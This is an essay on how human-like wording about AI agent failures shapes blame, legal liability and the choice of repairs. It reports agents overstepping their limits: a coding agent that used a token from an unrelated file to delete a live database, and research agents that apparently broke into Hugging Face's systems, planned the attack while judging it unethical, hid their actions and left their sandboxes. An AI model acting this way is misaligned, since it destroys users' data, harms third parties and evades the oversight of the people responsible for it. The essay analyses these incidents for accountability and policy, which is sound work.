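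In the first study, people who saw the AI as more human-like than the typical participant did gave it more responsibility, with an average rating of 4.75 against 3.03. They also gave more to the technologist who created the learning algorithm and to the crowd whose pictures trained it. Their ratings of the artist who used the system didn't change, but the artist's share of the total fell because everyone else's ratings went up, as in the previous example.

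The second study, with roughly 320 people, described the AI either as a tool in the artist's hands or as an artist itself. When the AI was described as an artist, participants rated it and the technologist as more responsible, and the human artist as less responsible. They divided about $400,000 in awards or fines in much the same way. Dividing a fixed sum has the problem already described, but the separate responsibility ratings do not, so this is one of the few cases in these experiments where participants really held a human less responsible.

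Epstein and colleagues point out that their two descriptions of the AI differed in what it did as well as in wording. The AI took independent actions only when it was described as an artist rather than a tool. Someone who holds the human artist less responsible when the AI did more of the work may be judging the facts correctly, rather than being misled by a metaphor.

An AI agent's failure often involves one company that uses the agent, as the artist did, and another that makes it, as the technologist did. If the result carries over from art to databases, "The agent destroyed our database" would shift blame from the company that handed over the password to the agent's developer. This is an extrapolation, but it is a good reason not to assume that all companies benefit from the same wording. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had both built the models and run the tests, so there was no separate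 user to share the blame.

### When the facts change instead of the words

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants that varied what the AI did. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without each party. The table gives the average blame ratings.

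| Experiment | What happened in the story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 45.0 | 78.4 |
| 2 | User orders hacking, AI carries it out | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| 2 | User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| 2 | AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |
| 3 | AI orders hacking, person carries it out | 86.5 | 57.2 |
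| 3 | AI asks for money, person chooses hacking | 93.8 | 25.3 |
| 5 | User asks for money, a language model plans the hacking and a tool does it | 28.2 | 69.9 (model), 79.3 (tool) |

The first experiment had 50 participants and each of the others had about 160. The results partly fit the questions that Malle and colleagues describe. When one party made a harmless request and the other chose to hack, the hacker got more of the blame, whether human or AI. In the first experiment, 26 per cent of the written explanations referred to intention or foresight and 20 per cent to the AI's autonomy. But participants judged people more harshly than AIs. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, the human got more of the blame in either role. A person who chose to hack after a harmless request received a blame score of 93.8, 20 points higher than an AI that did the same.

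In the second experiment, a sinister motive made almost no difference to blame once the AI had chosen to commit a crime, which counts against a common fear about dramatic stories. In the version where the AI chose its own goal, it was seeking power and wanted money to influence society. Blame was nearly unchanged for both the AI (73.2 against 73.7) and the user (49.4 against 49.7).

The fourth experiment introduced the developer. In one version, the developer knew from security tests that the system could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. In another, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants saw the developer as highly causal in both versions, and as about as causal as the AI that did the hacking when the tests had been skipped. Adding the developer left ratings of the AI largely unchanged but lowered those of the user.

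In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that interpreted the request and a tool that acted on it. When the user had only asked for money, blame for the user was 28.2, compared with 49.7 when a single AI system did the same thing. The more mechanistic description seems to have made the user look less important, perhaps because readers spread responsibility over more parts. This runs against the expectation that technical detail directs attention back to people. However, the two figures come from different participants in separate experiments, so the comparison is less secure than one within a single experiment. The story also had no developer or company in it.

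None of these experiments compares "hacked" with a milder verb for the same act, but they do give a sense of scale. Changing who chose the crime moved blame for the user by 37 points out of 100, while Petersen and Almor's change of wording moved average ratings by less than three. The materials differ too much for a strict comparison, but getting the facts about instructions and permissions wrong in a report will probably mislead readers about blame far more than using a poor verb.

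### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator, who takes the blame when an automated system fails but may have had little control over it. The operator shields the system and its makers from blame, as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Epstein and colleagues give the example of an airline customer who shouts at the employee at the desk about a cancelled flight. In the case of the deleted table, the person most at risk of being blamed this way would be whoever typed "Tidy up the test system."

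Elish's argument rests mainly on case histories, including aviation accidents, but experiments partly support it. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, had 300 people judge a legal recommendation that had gone wrong because mitigating information had been given too little weight. As the AI's role grew from finding documents to doing most of the analysis, ratings of the human reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 and then 3.87 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 3.22 and then 4.76.

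People therefore do make allowances for an operator who has lost control, which is less unjust than the crumple zone idea implies. But the reviewer who mainly checked for obvious procedural errors still got a rating more than two thirds as high as the one who did the analysis. Participants could rate only the reviewer and the AI, not the office that had designed such a process or the firm that had sold the software. The study therefore can't show whether the reviewer was taking blame that belonged to either of them.

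Carro and Lagnado's fourth experiment comes closer to testing that. When the user was the only human in the story, participants gave the user substantial blame for a harmless request. Once they read about the developer's negligence, they were more lenient toward the user, even though in the version with the harmless request the user had now also left the system unsupervised. People apparently blame the nearest human partly because the story mentions no other. A failure report that mentions the engineer but leaves out the company's backup policy could direct blame at the engineer in the same way, without using any human-like language.

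Using an AI system doesn't reliably excuse its user. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, a preregistered experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore, measured how much blame participants thought a person deserved for producing harmful text with or without a language model. British participants blamed the person more when they had used one.

Human-like wording and the crumple zone thus have opposite effects on how much blame the user gets. The user tends to look less responsible when the software looks like an artist or a culprit than when it looks like an ordinary tool. A developer that wanted to protect itself might therefore do better to write "user error" than "the agent went rogue".

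### When a human-like machine hurts the company

Research on consumers gives the clearest evidence that human-like language does not generally shield companies from blame. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) ran eight experiments on how people respond to a brand after an error has caused harm. People responded less negatively when an algorithm had made the error than when a person had, because they saw less of a mind in the algorithm and held it less responsible. But this advantage shrank when the algorithm seemed human. These results suggest that a company would do better to report a "computer error" than to say that its agent "panicked".

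In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) analysed data from an international telecommunications company and ran four experiments with customer-service chatbots. Customers who were already angry were less satisfied, thought less of the company and were less inclined to buy from it again if the chatbot was human-like. Customers who weren't angry showed no such effect. Crolic and colleagues think the angry customers were disappointed, because a bot with a name and a face leads people to expect more help than it can give.

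Both papers measured opinions of a company more than blame for a particular act, and Crolic and colleagues varied the chatbot itself, not a report about it. So they don't refute Joo's result about shares, but they show that people can blame the machine and also think worse of its owner. This may be because people expect an employer to answer for its staff, and expect the same of a company whose agent seems like an employee. *The Double Standard of Ownership* found that participants never blamed property more than its owner, which fits this explanation, but it didn't test descriptions of AI agents.

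### Which claims about shielding hold up

People probably blame an AI system more when it seems to have a mind. Joo found this with both rating methods, and Epstein and colleagues found it when they described the AI as an artist. The effect of wording alone is less certain. Petersen and Almor found it mainly in readers with little experience of AI, and the Vanderbilt thesis didn't find it.

The evidence that this extra blame reduces blame on the company is much weaker. In Joo's first and third studies, which measured shares of blame, the company's share fell, but the company still received more blame than the AI. The second study used separate ratings and found no fall. Petersen and Almor report a fall in separate ratings, but their own averages point the other way. The claim that human-like language "lets companies off the hook" is therefore a hypothesis, and the consumer research gives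 some reason to expect the opposite.

The narrower claim that presenting the AI as an agent can protect the person or firm that used it is more plausible. The separate ratings in Epstein and colleagues' second study support this, though the AI's actions changed along with its description. A company may also pay less when somebody divides a fixed bill, because a smaller share is enough to reduce its payment.

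None of these experiments compared a report that an agent "panicked", "lied" or "went rogue" after deleting a database with a plain account of the same commands. The biographies of Tay and Tony used more human-like language than any headline, and the verbs in the Dr. A.I. story were milder than those in many headlines. Reports of real failures also differ in whether they mention human decisions, such as reusing a password, not keeping a backup or ignoring an alert. Readers can't apply the tests of duty and ability to decisions they don't know about, so a report that omits them can protect a company from blame, whatever verbs it uses for the agent.

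## Legal responsibility when software is said to have acted on its own

The experiments on blame measured opinions, but a court can order a company to pay. The best-known case about a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could travel first and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

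Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", called the argument remarkable and rejected it. It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

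Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a false statement, a lack of reasonable care in making it, and a loss to someone who reasonably relied on it. None of these elements depends on what the chatbot knew or meant, so the award would have been the same whether the error was described as "the chatbot lied" or "the website displayed a false sentence."

The case is a weak precedent, though. Other courts don't have to follow it, and the phrase about a separate legal entity is the tribunal's paraphrase of an argument the airline hardly developed. The chatbot also only answered questions, whereas an agent that breaks into another company's servers raises a harder problem, because hacking laws generally apply only to people who gained access on purpose.

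### The regulator's answer

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that anybody intended harm. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, its chair, Andrew Ferguson, criticised human-like language about AI agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they had caused, according to *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan). He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026) summarises his message as a warning that human operators are accountable for "rogue" AI.

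Within a week, news reports confirmed that the FTC had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the research group that had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The FTC investigation reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents operated outside their sandboxes. The FTC planned to seek information and testimony from executives, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. Opening an investigation doesn't establish that any of the three broke the law.

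Calling software a tool doesn't settle which company is responsible for it. In 2024 Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. He objected to punishing a developer on the grounds that other people might misuse a product with many uses, and the FTC withdrew the order in late 2025, under his leadership. The word "tool" favoured the developer in that case, but in 2026 Ferguson used it against developers. OpenAI had no separate user to blame, but if a customer's coding agent deletes the customer's own database, calling the agent only a tool could help its developer.

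### The missing intention

Lawyers worry about a gap in criminal law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, is listed as a witness on the official page for a subcommittee hearing on 30 September (Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs, *Rogue AI*, 2026). He suggested taking any of the long reports on the OpenAI incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He said the result would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". Johnson (2026) quotes this in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* and explains why the real reports are not an indictment.

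Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly or intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or went beyond the access they had. According to the Department of Justice, this includes showing that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised. One of the Act's offences covers reckless damage, but it still requires intentional access.

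No evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI ordered the Hugging Face attack or knew of it while it was happening. The warning signs that staff noticed came before it began. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not rely on the current Act to bring charges over such hacks. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, likewise writes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

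Ferguson's description of agents as tools doesn't close this gap. Treating the agents as OpenAI's tools may make the access OpenAI's act, but it doesn't make the access intentional when no person intended it. A burglar who uses a crowbar is responsible for the break-in because he chose the house, but nobody chose Hugging Face for the agents. If a power saw kicks back and injures a bystander, its owner may owe damages for using it carelessly but hasn't committed an intentional assault.

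Treating the agents as actors may supply something like an intention, since METR found traces in which agents planned the attack and judged it unethical. But a court can't convict software, which is not a legal person, and the software's intention doesn't automatically count as the company's. American courts do convict companies for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit, but that rule relies on a human employee with a guilty state of mind. Calling the software an "agent" doesn't make the rule apply, because in law an agent is a person who acts on another's behalf. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

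The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) likewise advises that a human who knowingly broke in like this would have committed a crime, but that the position is more complex when an agent does it. It also uses "rogue" in a much milder sense than most readers would, explaining that a rogue agent may simply be pursuing its assigned goal by methods outside its authorised scope.

Some lawyers think companies will soon be unable to rely on the gap. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note in *AI Gone Rogue* that Anthropic also disclosed in the summer that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first company could say it didn't know its agents might do this, so later incidents are at least "knowing". If a developer knows that agents sometimes break into other people's systems, that is good evidence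 that it took an obvious risk. But it may still have been unaware of a particular break-in at the time, so a prosecutor relying on Kajunju's argument would need a court to interpret the statute more broadly.

Civil courts may have to decide a similar point first. On 29 September, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, rather than damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The California law generally covers people who "knowingly" gain access, so OpenAI can argue that no person knowingly gained access.

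### Moving the question to an earlier decision

Ohm told the senators that other laws could already apply, including state negligence and product-liability law and the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. He praised the common law, which judges develop case by case, as "flexible and adaptable", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But he expected confusing rulings and preferred new legislation. He recommended strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, when AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, he also suggested letting people sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute when an agent commits a cyberattack. Victims can already bring some suits under the Act, but only over conduct that violates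 it, so the problem of intent arises in those suits too.

The subcommittee's chairman, Republican Josh Hawley, and Democrat Chris Murphy proposed amending the hacking statute. Their bill would create both criminal and civil liability for operators and developers, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could do it.

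Under that standard, a prosecutor wouldn't have to show that anyone intended to enter Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI knew that its models could hack, since it was testing that ability. The argument would be about whether OpenAI took enough precautions, given that it switched off safeguards and resumed the test after agents had taken over a server. Jurors would be judging people's decisions, so it wouldn't matter whether the agents "wanted" anything.

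| Rule | What the claimant or prosecutor must show about a person's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Strict product liability | nothing, if the product was defective and caused the harm |
| US ban on unfair or deceptive practices | no intention to harm or deceive |
| Negligence, including *Moffatt* | no intention, but a lack of reasonable care |
| Hawley–Murphy bill, for developers | knew or should have known of the agent's hacking ability, and lacked reasonable precautions |
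| California computer-access law | generally, knowing access |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | intentional access, and awareness of the facts that made it unauthorised |

Politicians who want less regulation oppose the bill, but the Democrats' gains in the November elections may help it. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats plan to investigate AI firms and introduce new rules in response to the hacks, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws.

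### What mock jurors did with the software's share

Even under rules that don't require intent, someone has to divide the fault. An American jury can't assign any to an AI system, because the system can't be a defendant or pay compensation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* tested what people do with the blame they would have given to the software. After some training in what counts as legal fault, 199 American participants each judged two of four invented accidents: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data.

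The deletion resembles the case of the customer table. An AI system wiped files on a shared server whose manager, the victim, had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels. The experiment had three rounds:

1. Participants divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself.
2. They learned that an AI system can't bear legal fault, and divided the 100 per cent again among the other three.
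3. They learned the rules that convert fault into money, and divided it once more while a calculator showed who would owe what.

In the first round, 69 of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both accidents (36 per cent) assigned the AI some fault at least once. The AI received a share of the fault in 97 of 389 judgements, or about a quarter. Participants faulted it most often for the leaked manuscript and the deleted data, in nearly four out of ten judgements. One participant gave the AI 65 per cent because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and put no separate blame on the company that deployed it. Another gave it 35 per cent but noted that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

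When participants could no longer blame the AI, they often gave some of its share to the victim or the user. In 71 of the 97 judgements (73 per cent), the share of the victim, the user or both rose by more than a small tolerance. This figure overstates how far people favoured the deployer, because a participant who simply kept the other three shares in proportion would raise all of them. Compared with a proportional split, the victim or user still received extra blame in 26 of 95 judgements (27 per cent).

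Three participants judging the leaked manuscript each began by assigning 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. They then redistributed the AI's 15 points in different ways. The last two columns apply their answers to a loss of $100,000, under rules that reduce the award by the victim's share and make each defendant pay only its own share.

| Second division | Victim | Deployer | User | Victim recovers | If the user can't pay |
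|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Everyone's share rises in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Victim and user take more, deployer less | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The loss to the victim can be much larger in places where the law sets a threshold. Under one common American rule, a victim who bears half the fault or more recovers nothing. If *v* is the victim's share and *L* the loss, then

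recovery = *L* × (1 − *v*) if *v* is below 50 per cent, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a juror would give the victim 45 per cent of the fault, the deployer 25, the user 20 and the AI 10. If the juror assigns the AI's share to the deployer, the victim stays at 45 per cent and recovers $55,000 of a $100,000 loss. If the juror instead divides the AI's share among the other three in proportion, the victim's share rises to 45/90, or 50 per cent. Under a rule that bars recovery at 50 per cent, the victim then gets nothing, even though the juror thinks no worse of the victim.

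Jurors who knew about the threshold could try to avoid this result. One participant in the study assigned the victim of the data loss 50 per cent of the responsibility in the second round and 49 in the third, which would raise the award for the same loss from nothing to $51,000. But such changes were rare. Only 10 of 258 judgements by people who had learned about a threshold crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 by people who had not. Those who explained their change gave new arguments about the facts or repeated old ones, and none mentioned the money.

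The study proposes that negligent deployers and users of generative AI should each be liable for the victim's whole recoverable loss, a rule called joint and several liability. In the last row of the table, the victim could then collect $75,000 from the deployer even if the user had no money. The rule would not restore the other $15,000 that the victim would have recovered if the deployer had taken the AI's share. In 23 of the 97 judgements, the extra blame went only to the victim, so the proposal would not help in those cases.

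The experiment doesn't show that human-like wording causes any of this, because every participant read the same descriptions. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used assigned only slightly more fault to the AI in the stories, and the correlations (0.12 for planning and self-control, 0.11 for feeling) could easily be due to chance. The study also had no group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some of the shift in fault may have occurred because people changed their minds. Real jurors hear lawyers argue and discuss the case with one another. They also never get to blame the AI on a verdict form first, so they may reason differently from participants who had that option and then lost it.

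### Whether the wording helps companies escape

The AI scholar Kate Crawford calls the use of human-like language to avoid responsibility "accountability laundering". Brookings makes a similar charge. At the hearing, Hawley accused AI executives of saying that their product is out of control and then adding, "But we're not responsible for it."

Courts and regulators have so far given that kind of argument little support. The tribunal in *Moffatt* rejected it, and the head of the FTC publicly attacked it. A Colorado law of 2026 divides fault in certain discrimination cases among developers and deployers, leaving none for the software. The word "rogue" does not seem to make politicians lenient either. Hawley's hearing had the word in its title, but he said there of AI agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product", and argued that their makers should be responsible for the harm.

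This record is short, and it leaves out disputes that settle and cases that regulators never open. A human-like account might matter in those cases if it persuaded a victim that there was nobody to sue. The mock jurors' responses also show how a company could benefit without convincing any judge that software is a person, because blame that people first put on the machine may end up with the user or the victim.

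However, OpenAI's best defence to a hacking charge, that no employee ordered or knew of the access, doesn't depend on human-like language because it involves no claim about the agents' minds. Replacing every "decided" in the incident reports with "output a command" would leave that defence intact. Human-like wording might even weaken it with a jury, since the passages that make Ohm's imagined indictment persuasive describe the agents planning, recognising limits and hiding what they did.

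Companies might also be worse off if courts took the comparison with people seriously. An employer is generally liable for the whole share of fault that a jury assigns to an employee acting in the course of the job. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which jurors assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64 per cent put the employer over the state's 60 per cent threshold for joint and several liability. If a company's software counted as an employee, the software's share of fault would be added to the company's in the same way. The company could also face strict liability if its software counted as a product, as software does under European Union rules for products released from 9 December 2026.

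Brookings is more convincing about the wording of statutes than about headlines, because a statute determines who has which duties. It recommends using "decide" only when a person or institution acts with legal effect, and replacing statutory sentences such as "AI verifies identity" with ones that name the contractor, the developer and the required thresholds. If a law regulates only decisions "made by AI", a company might argue that a decision was human because an employee routinely clicked to approve it. Lawmakers can avoid that argument by stating who must test the system, who may switch off its safeguards and who pays when it causes harm.

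## How the description steers the choice of repair

A law can require a company to prevent the next accident without specifying how, so somebody still has to choose between retraining a model, changing a password and paying for backups. Critics of human-like language think that the wording of a failure report influences this choice. They argue that a description names a cause, the cause suggests a remedy, and that remedy gets the money and attention.

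In the invented case of the deleted customer table, the first two steps might go like this:

| Description | Cause it names | Repair it suggests | Who can make the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The agent went rogue" | bad character | retrain or withdraw the model | the model's developer |
| "The agent's password opened the live database" | excess permission | separate, limited passwords | the company using the agent |
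| "Nobody tried the agent on a copy first" | poor testing | trial runs before live use | the company, or the developer |
| "The company never switched backups on" | no means of recovery | backups | the company using the agent |

The company that lost the table can change its passwords in an afternoon but can't retrain another firm's model. Managers who conclude that "the agent went rogue" may therefore neglect the repairs they can make themselves.

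The argument has a weak point at the second step, because "went rogue" fits more than one remedy. An employer who stops trusting an employee may dismiss him or just take away his keys. Someone who sees the agent as a culprit could therefore want tighter access controls more than someone who sees it as a faulty program.

### Crash reports and crime metaphors

The closest experiments concern road accidents and crime, so they apply to AI agents only by analogy. Goddard and colleagues (2019) had people read a news story about a car crash involving a pedestrian, then asked who was responsible and what should change. *Research*, a summary from Rutgers University (Hannigan, 2021), describes three kinds of story. The first followed usual press habits, such as making the pedestrian the focus of the sentence. The second made the driver the focus and replaced "accident" with "crash". The third added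 crash statistics and a description of the road.

Readers of the driver-focused story were much less likely to blame the pedestrian. *From Victim Blaming to Solutions Media Tip Sheet* (2023), by the cyclist and pedestrian advocacy group BikePGH, puts the fall at 30 per cent. Readers of the third kind of story shifted blame from the pedestrian to the road, and were more likely to support lower speed limits and changes to street design.

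The third story contained facts that the standard one lacked, so wording alone can't explain its effect on preferred solutions. A reader who learns that a road is fast and badly designed has a good reason to want a different road. A failure report could likewise add a sentence about the shared password or about similar deletions at other companies without removing any human-like verbs.

Hannigan also objects to the phrase "a car hit a person" because it makes an object the doer, and adds that the phrase doesn't belong in crash reports until self-driving cars are available. An AI agent is more like a self-driving car than an ordinary one. Naming the driver corrects a report about an ordinary car, but when an agent fails, there may have been nobody operating it, only people who set it up.

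Experiments on crime metaphors come closer to testing the effect of a single word. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and half that it was a "virus infecting" it, with the same statistics in both versions. The students then wrote what the city should do. Two coders who didn't know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement (police, prisons) and reform (schools, jobs). Enforcement made up 74 per cent of the answers after "beast" and 56 per cent after "virus". Only 15 students named the metaphor as an influence on their answer.

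A later experiment in the same paper asked people which part of the problem they would investigate. When the metaphor came in the first sentence, 40 per cent of the "beast" readers chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22 per cent of the "virus" readers. A further experiment moved the metaphor to the last sentence, where it had no effect. It would be worrying if the effect of an early metaphor carried over to failure reports, because a headline comes first and could influence where an investigator chooses to look.

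However, the original result has not held up well. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments that added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. In the two that also asked for people's views beforehand, reading about crime moved people towards enforcement whichever word the text used. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had rated one of the five answers, neighbourhood watch schemes, as mildly enforcement-oriented in 2011 but as reform-oriented in 2014. When they recoded that answer, they found a small effect in both their own new data and that of Steen and colleagues. They then ran a cleaner test with only two answers, more street patrols or better education.

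| Experiment | Participants | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2011, several metaphorical phrases | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2011, one word changed | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| Steen and colleagues, largest experiment, first choice | 1,026, including the neutral group | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2015, two answers | 521 | 61% | 53% |

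The 2011 paper described the effect as larger than the difference of opinion between Democrats and Republicans. In the two-answer test of 2015, the metaphor shifted people's answers by about 8 points, while the two parties differed by 22. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) found the effect among 115 people, but only with a one-sided test and after excluding everyone who had proposed both kinds of measure equally. The effect was not significant under the original procedure.

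A wider review suggests that single words usually do little. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. They measured effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. Metaphorical words had an average effect of 0.04. Texts built around a metaphorical idea, such as an election treated as a contest of strategy, had an effect of 0.22. If answers follow a bell curve, *d* translates into the chance that a random reader of the metaphorical text leans further in its direction than a random reader of the plain text:

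P = Φ(*d* / √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is about 51 per cent for metaphorical words and 56 per cent for metaphorical ideas, where 50 would mean no effect. The effects were larger on people's beliefs than on their attitudes, and there was no reliable effect on their intentions.

If the results on crime carry over to AI failures, swapping "rogue" for "faulty" in a headline would probably change few decisions about repairs, while a whole article written as the story of a villain might change somewhat more. The effects could be larger than for crime, because most people already have opinions about crime but know much less about access tokens. Petersen and Almor's results on blame also hint that wording matters more to people with little experience of AI. But none of the crime experiments involved software, and participants in the experiments on blame for AI failures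 judged who was responsible, not what to repair.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Comparing how people described real failures with what they did about them provides a rougher check. The PocketOS case is especially useful because the customer and the hosting company both published long accounts within days.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. When the agent hit a mismatch between login credentials, it set out to get past the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

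To do that, the agent needed an API token, a long password that one program uses to send commands to another. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The agent sent a single delete command, and Railway's system deleted the live database in nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

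The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway kept them on the same volume they were meant to protect. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

An author can treat an agent's confession as damning evidence and still ask for technical repairs, such as better tokens. The post has the subtitle "It Confessed in Writing" and reprints the agent's self-accusation in full, but it also says that this "isn't a story about one bad agent or one bad API" and makes five demands, all technical. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) likewise reports that the founder put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's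 "deranged" decision.

Railway recovered the data by the following Monday. The next day it published an explanation by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The table compares Railway's response with the five demands.

| Demand | Railway's response |
|---|---|
| A confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself | no such step for the API, but a 48-hour period in which users can undo any deletion |
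| Tokens limited by operation, environment and resource | a promise to rework the screen where users create tokens |
| Backups stored away from the data | delayed deletion of backups; Railway says it already kept disaster copies elsewhere |
| Published commitments on recovery | none in the post |
| Safeguards outside the model's instructions | the delay on deletions, and a recommended connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools |

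Crane says every Railway token had unlimited power, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the set-up screen didn't make the choice clear. Both accounts support the same repair, because a user who can't tell how much a token permits is likely to create one that permits too much.

Railway's post uses language as human-like as any newspaper's. In its title the AI "wants" to destroy the database, and in the text the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step". Railway also promises that with the recommended connection "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That can only mean that the agent can't use tools outside the list, since it could still misuse a tool on it.

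### What the companies repaired

The same comparison is possible for Replit in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026.

| Incident | Human-like wording in public accounts | Main repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | "goes rogue", "lied", "panicked" | separate development and live databases; a compulsory search of the documentation; work on a mode for planning without changing code |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | "rogue", "goes haywire", "confession" | a 48-hour delay on deletions; delayed deletion of backups; a review of token creation |
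| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | "rogue", "conspiracy", "civilizations" | a rebuilt server with known routes blocked; later, an end to all use of the research model |

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced the separation of databases within days of Jason Lemkin's complaint and said the deletion should never have been possible. The agent had described its own failure as panic, but Replit does not seem to have tried to make the agent less prone to panic.

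Technical repair therefore got attention in all three cases, despite the human-like headlines. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) calls the PocketOS agent "rogue" and "trigger-happy", then lists Railway's changes accurately. In the comments, one reader asks why anyone would give an agent permission to run that delete command, and another asks why the work was anywhere near a live database. These two readers still thought about permissions after seeing the word "rogue", though readers of a hardware site aren't typical of the public.

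This is weak evidence that the wording is harmless. The engineers who chose the repairs had access to the logs, so they had little need to learn what had happened from headlines. Press coverage can't have influenced OpenAI's decision to rebuild its server in early July, because the public didn't yet know of the incident. All three failures also became famous, and there is no matching set of failures with dull headlines to compare them with. The publicity may even have helped. Railway changed a long-standing feature of its API in the same week that an angry customer's post about a confessing machine spread through the industry.

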